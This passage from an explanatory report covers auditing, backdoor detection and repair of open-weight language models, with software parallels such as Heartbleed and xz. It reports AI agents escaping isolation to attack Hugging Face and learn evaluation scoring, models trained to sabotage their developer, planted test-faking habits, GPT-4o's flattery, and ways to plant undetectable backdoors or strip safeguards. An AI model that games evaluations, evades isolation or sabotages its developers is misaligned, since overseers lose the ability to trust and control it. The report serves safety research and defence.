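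These results reflect the agent's ability as much as the tools' usefulness. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and often failed to use the tools it had. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered it plain text continuation without the second model's help, it never tried the tool in two thirds of its investigations. It also misread evidence. In one case, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests, which was closely related to the planted habit of faking solutions to programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same internal evidence.

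Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones because researchers add them in a short burst of extra training. That training leaves a concentrated mark on the weights, which an auditor can isolate by comparing the model before and after. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, describes one way to do this. The auditor subtracts the original weights from the altered ones, which leaves a table of differences for each part of the model:

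ΔW = W(altered) − W(original)

Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical technique, breaks each table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The auditor keeps only the strongest. According to the paper, this isolates planted behaviour because the extra training concentrates its effects in that pattern.

This method requires access to both sets of weights. A hospital could use it if it suspected a company of tampering with Llama before reselling it, since anyone can download the original. The method would be less useful for a fault that entered during pretraining, as the clinic's batch of bad translations may have done, because there is no earlier model without the fault to subtract.

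### Why weights are hard to read

A large model has billions of weights. Each sets how strongly one part of the network affects another and means almost nothing by itself. The fault that makes the clinic's model drop a negation may depend on small contributions from many weights, and the model has no single line of code that causes it.

Researchers have tried to find units larger than individual weights that people can understand. The most obvious candidate is the neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result. The standard view has been that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

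Recent work suggests that this view was too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

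If this holds for other models, auditors could label a model's parts with less effort and less distortion, but they would still have to work out how the parts combine. If the clinic's programmers found a neuron that responds to negation, they could check whether it is active when the model reads "do not take these tablets". If it is, the model has detected the negation but lost it later, and the programmers would have to trace the fault through the rest of the network.

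A deliberate backdoor is even harder to find, because its maker can design it to escape inspection. An auditor cannot try every possible trigger. The 10,000 most common words alone form a trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years.

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. Like modern cryptography, the proof relies on a mathematical problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Telling the tampered model from a clean one would require solving that problem.

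The result for auditors who have the weights covers much simpler networks than today's language models, and it does not suggest that anyone has released such a backdoor. But if the cryptographic assumptions are right, no scanner can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every network, even if researchers get much better at interpreting neurons.

Ordinary backdoors are less well hidden. Zingg and colleagues report that some detectors examine a model's answers and others its weights, and that both kinds have worked in experiments. However, they often fail when an attacker has poisoned the model to misbehave without a trigger. A clean result is therefore modest evidence that a model is safe, and stronger evidence that nobody used an attack the detector was designed to catch.

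### What auditors with privileged access have seen

The external investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face relied on privileged access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

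To learn this, the investigators needed records of what particular agents had written and done over a particular period, and only OpenAI had those records. Nobody could have learned it from the agents' weights. The same model might never behave this way in a setting with different instructions and no message board.

OpenAI controlled that access, as Goyal and colleagues described. The investigators could study what the agents had done, but they could not query the main model to test what it would do if circumstances changed. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can test it as often as they like but has no record of what it has done for Z.ai's customers.

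To measure the most that closed American models can do, the government evaluator CAISI used versions without the filters that the companies normally apply on their servers. The public cannot get these versions, but anyone can get something similar by downloading an open-weight model. Independent researchers could therefore check CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 more easily than its figures for the American models.

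Developers have the fullest access, and some have tested how well they use it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested the company's pre-release audit on five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Five models are a small sample, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The AuditBench results suggest that concealment would have made the task considerably harder.

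Privileged access and published weights are poor substitutes for each other. Privileged access is better for reconstructing an incident or examining how a company runs its models, while published weights are better for repeated testing and for checking an official evaluator's figures.

### The House committees' report on Chinese models

American officials have been able to examine the weights of China's best-known open models, but many still do not trust the models. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began jointly investigating American companies that use them. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results in November.

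The investigation confirmed one benefit of downloadable weights. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accepted that this arrangement substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. A company can check whether data is being sent there by controlling the servers and monitoring their network traffic, without understanding the weights.

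The chairmen's remaining worries are harder to verify. They argue that every product built on a model inherits the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. They also find that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The Qwen3-Coder result lends this some support, since testers who never varied the customer's name would have missed the difference. But the same argument applies to any model whose training data are secret, including American ones.

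Publishing weights makes it easier to hide which model a product uses, because anyone can download the model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The buyer then loses the most basic assurance that open weights offer, which is knowing what model is running. A clinic might buy translation software without ever learning that it contains a modified Qwen.

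Some of the report's reasons for caution would hold even if an auditor could prove that every model was free of backdoors. The chairmen complain that Chinese developers copied the abilities of American models, and they warn that attackers can strip a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also fear dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models once they are entrenched would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

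The chairmen want companies to know which models they are running, and they want an American alternative that companies can download and adapt. That would address their concerns about China's influence and about supply. Companies would not necessarily learn more about how the model was trained, because an American developer can withhold its training data just as Alibaba does.

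## Who looks at open models, and whether faults can be fixed

Free software advocates have long argued that faults in a public program will soon be found because so many people can look for them. The programmer Eric Raymond put this as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which is known as Linus's law after the founder of Linux. *Increased security through open source* (2008) supports the claim by arguing that users can inspect a program themselves or hire a reviewer of their choice, that different users will find different bugs, and that anyone can write the repair. It adds that developers have to be more careful when they expect strangers to read their code.

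### The record in software

A bug called Heartbleed tested this argument in 2014. It was in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. One OpenSSL feature lets a computer keep a connection open by sending a short message and getting it back. The code did not check that the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a nearly empty message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including secret keys.

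The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went undetected for over two years and affected an estimated 500,000 or more servers, according to *Heartbleed* (Harris, 2018). Schneier writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that the mistake should have been obvious, but that none of the thousands of large companies using the code took the time to review it after its release. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation told Communications of the ACM that visible code is no help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. His foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. *More than a year after Heartbleed has anything changed*, from OpenForum Europe, reports that 19 companies pledged almost $4 million for critical free software after the bug became public. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

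Outside researchers at Google and at a Finnish testing company eventually discovered Heartbleed independently, and both groups had been paid to look.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reconstructs the 2024 attack on xz Utils, a free compression library. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, useful patches in late 2021. Other messages on the project's mailing list put sustained pressure on the lead maintainer, and Jia Tan gradually gained control. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used the library, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

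The programmer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on his Debian systems were using too much processor time. He traced the problem to a backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. One part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, so anyone who had read just the public repository would have missed that part (Freund, 2024). *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that early detection prevented widespread exploitation.

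Freund's first clue was the program's behaviour, but access to the source code helped him find the cause and prove it to everyone else. People who use an AI model can notice odd behaviour just as easily. Finding and proving the cause is harder, because they may not have the training data, and even if they do, they may not be able to tell which documents were responsible.

Studies comparing open and closed programs have not found the clear advantage that Linus's law predicts. *Increased security through open source* cites evidence that open source developers release patches almost twice as fast, but Sridhar and Altinkemer compared operating systems and found open source only slightly faster. Zingg and colleagues cite a comparison in which the number and severity of vulnerabilities did not differ significantly, though it covered only 17 programs, too few to rule out a modest difference. *Vulnerability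 Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) mentions a study that linked more collaboration with more vulnerabilities. But vulnerability counts include only the flaws that people have found, so a program can look worse because more people have examined it.

Some programs also get much more attention than others. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020) reports GitHub's finding that vulnerabilities in the software libraries it studied went undetected for four years on average. It contrasts this with the security code in Linux, which many very good engineers have examined.

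### Who examines open models

No one seems to have counted how many released models have been independently evaluated. The closest figures cover what developers report about their own work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of ten leading open-weight models released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. The table shows the number of models whose documentation mentioned each kind of safety work.

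| Safety work | Models that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Marking or tracing copies of the model | 0 |

A developer may have done some of this without mentioning it. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had tampering tests. Documentation for six models mentioned data selection, but two of the six had no more than three sentences on it. If some of the most popular models have documentation this thin, an obscure translation model is unlikely to have better.

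Established, funded outside evaluators, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, have concentrated on prominent models. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet has the means to evaluate the thousands of others, and that even Hugging Face struggles to identify models that break its content rules. Some major developers also discourage volunteers. They do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their models in good faith, and some impose terms that hinder such tests.

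Most of the remaining scrutiny comes from users. On the forum r/LocalLLaMA, Lee and colleagues found members trying new models on their own tasks, reporting failures and challenging developers who seemed to have picked only flattering benchmarks. When one member measured how much compression reduced a model's quality, others contributed more tests. But volunteers also shared many compressed models without standard evaluation, and people often chose a model based on what their hardware could run.

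This kind of review is good at exposing inflated scores but much less suited to finding rare faults. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that users switch whenever a newer model beats the last one, so most of a model's users may have left before anyone discovers a subtle error. Heartbleed took two years to surface even though people kept using the program that contained it. The clinic can't count on hobbyists to test whether a model drops the word "not" from rare constructions in discharge letters.

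Outsiders can review the pipeline's code as they would any other program. Researchers have found malicious code in the loading scripts of some models on Hugging Face.

Research on open models also helps people who never use one. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers learned much of what is known about language models' vulnerabilities by studying open-weight models, then applied it to closed ones. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Attackers benefit too, since some attacks developed on open weights also succeed against closed models. The company that runs a closed model can respond by changing the copy on its servers, but users of the open model where researchers found the weakness may get no fix.

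### Four ways to mend a model

OpenSSL's developers could fix Heartbleed by adding the missing length check. A model has no equivalent line of code to correct, so its developer has to choose among less precise methods. The table compares four of them, based mainly on work by Zingg and colleagues and by Casper and colleagues.

| Method | What it involves | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training the finished model a little further on good examples | Low | Uncertain, because it may hide the fault instead of removing it |
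| Unlearning | Further training meant to erase particular knowledge or abilities | Low | Poor if anyone later trains the model on the same material |
| Output filter | A separate program that checks each answer | Low, but it has to run every time | Useful while it is on, but anyone who runs the model can turn it off |
| Retraining | Training a new model from corrected data | Very high | The best of the four, though the new model may make different mistakes |

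Researchers have tested unlearning mostly on dangerous knowledge. A common benchmark, WMDP-Bio, asks multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied a standard unlearning method to a model with seven billion parameters, and the model's accuracy fell to 26 percent, about what guessing among four options would achieve. After three passes through material on the subject, the model recovered to 51 percent. In a test where it relearned from 60 examples, it reached 63 percent.

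Other methods have done little better. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known ones and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings. Developers of such methods often report resistance to thousands of training examples. But Casper and colleagues write that when other teams attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

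The clinic would not attack its own repair, but ordinary use can also undo one. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when the model is compressed to four bits per weight, which many people do to fit a model on a cheaper computer. Further training on harmless text can have the same effect. Nobody in these studies was correcting a translation error, and fine-tuning may work better for that. Still, the clinic should repeat its tests on discharge letters every time it compresses or adapts the model.

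An output filter would suit the clinic well. The clinic's programmers could write a small program that holds back any translation with fewer negations than the original and sends it to a human translator. The model would still have the fault, but fewer patients would receive wrong instructions.

Retraining the model without the bad translations removes their influence completely, but only if someone has found them all. Even if the clinic could afford to retrain, it would have to test the new model from scratch.

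### Why fixes do not reach downloaded copies

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Users did not have to do anything, because OpenAI replaced the model on its own servers, which handled all their requests.

OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way. Casper and colleagues note that people were downloading this open-weight model more than three million times a month. Each download puts a copy on a computer that OpenAI does not control and that may be offline. If OpenAI published a corrected version, every user would have to hear about it, decide to install it and replace the old files. Anyone who had trained the model further, or derived another model from it in some other way, would have to repeat that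 work on the new version.

In principle, somebody could build a service that updates models the way package managers update free software. It would help the clinic, but people who prefer the faulty version would ignore it.

### Filtering the data before training

If developers cannot reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, they can try to prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

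The full filter worked in two stages.

1. A program searched every document for words on a list of specialised terms. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need further checks.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to exclude.

Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents.

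The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models given the best existing safeguards after training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not weaken the filtered models, but it quickly disabled the safeguards the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after training.

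This is the strongest evidence that the makers of an open-weight model can give it a safeguard that lasts after release. But the filtered models could still answer the dangerous questions when given the relevant passage, as a model with a search tool would be. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such passages. The tests were also limited to multiple-choice questions and fairly small models that had not been trained for conversation.

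Even 10,000 steps take little computing power. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting good training text to be the attacker's main difficulty, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Later results are mixed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. The model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When they also trained the model at regular intervals to become worse at predicting some of the removed documents, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. This suggests that filtering gives less protection in some subjects than in others, but it does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical prose is a different test from answering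 specialised questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual words instead of whole documents, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. It warns that very capable models might still learn from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for general tendencies. Models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents but can pick up a tendency from almost any text. The clinic's fault is hard to classify, because dropping "not" is a habit but may have come from a single batch of translations.

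### Whether others can reuse the fix

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, the filtering code and the tests, and other researchers have used them. *Bergson* (2026) took the most strictly filtered model, taught it some of the missing biology, and estimated which words had taught it most. Removing the most influential tenth of the words before retraining raised the model's error about 20 times as much as removing a random tenth. A future filter could use such estimates to keep more of the harmless text.

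Commercial developers have disclosed less. Several say they filter their training data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They add that model documentation often omits how much data the developer filtered, which makes it difficult to compare filters. If developers published their pipelines, others could copy the filters that work and avoid the ones that don't.

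Publishing a filter for dangerous material is risky because anyone can run it on public data and keep the documents it rejects, which contain the text an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their collection of removed documents as a precaution, even though the material was fairly harmless. A filter for bad translations doesn't carry this risk, so every developer of a medical model could safely share one.

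A reused filter or a corrected dataset, such as the cleaned version of LAION-5B, only helps when someone trains a new model with it, so neither fixes the models that people already have.

### Repair without the developer's help

Advocates of free software can point out that GPT-4o's fault arrived in an update that users had not chosen. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about similar surprises, including unannounced changes to a closed service that broke one member's work. A clinic that has tested a downloaded model on a thousand letters can keep that exact version for as long as it has a computer to run it. Its test results then stay valid, although the model also keeps any faults the tests missed.

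Freedom to modify a model matters most when its developer has no interest in fixing a fault. A large company may not care about a mistake that affects a few hundred patients who speak a minor language. A clinic using a closed model can complain or find another supplier, whereas one with open weights can fine-tune the model itself or pay someone to do so. Zingg and colleagues note that people already improve open models this way for languages that are poorly represented in the training data.

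The same freedom lets people remove safeguards that the developer added for good reason. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Some users regard that as a repair too. Members of r/LocalLLaMA compared a model with strict safety filters to a knife too dull to cut.

Lee and colleagues describe a lasting community repair. Many people run models at home with a free program called llama.cpp, but its new versions kept breaking compatibility with older model files. Users complained, asked the maintainers for more stability and supported a new standard file format. One experienced member then copied the program's source code and started a separate version, KoboldCpp, that put stability first. Free software licences are meant to allow this, and it worked because the fault was in code that a person could read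 and edit.

In the closest example involving weights, people extended a model rather than repairing it. A member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared them publicly. A group of hospitals could pool its resources in the same way to correct the clinic's model and publish the result. Each hospital would then have to find out that the corrected version existed and test it on its own letters, because the extra training might have changed other translations.
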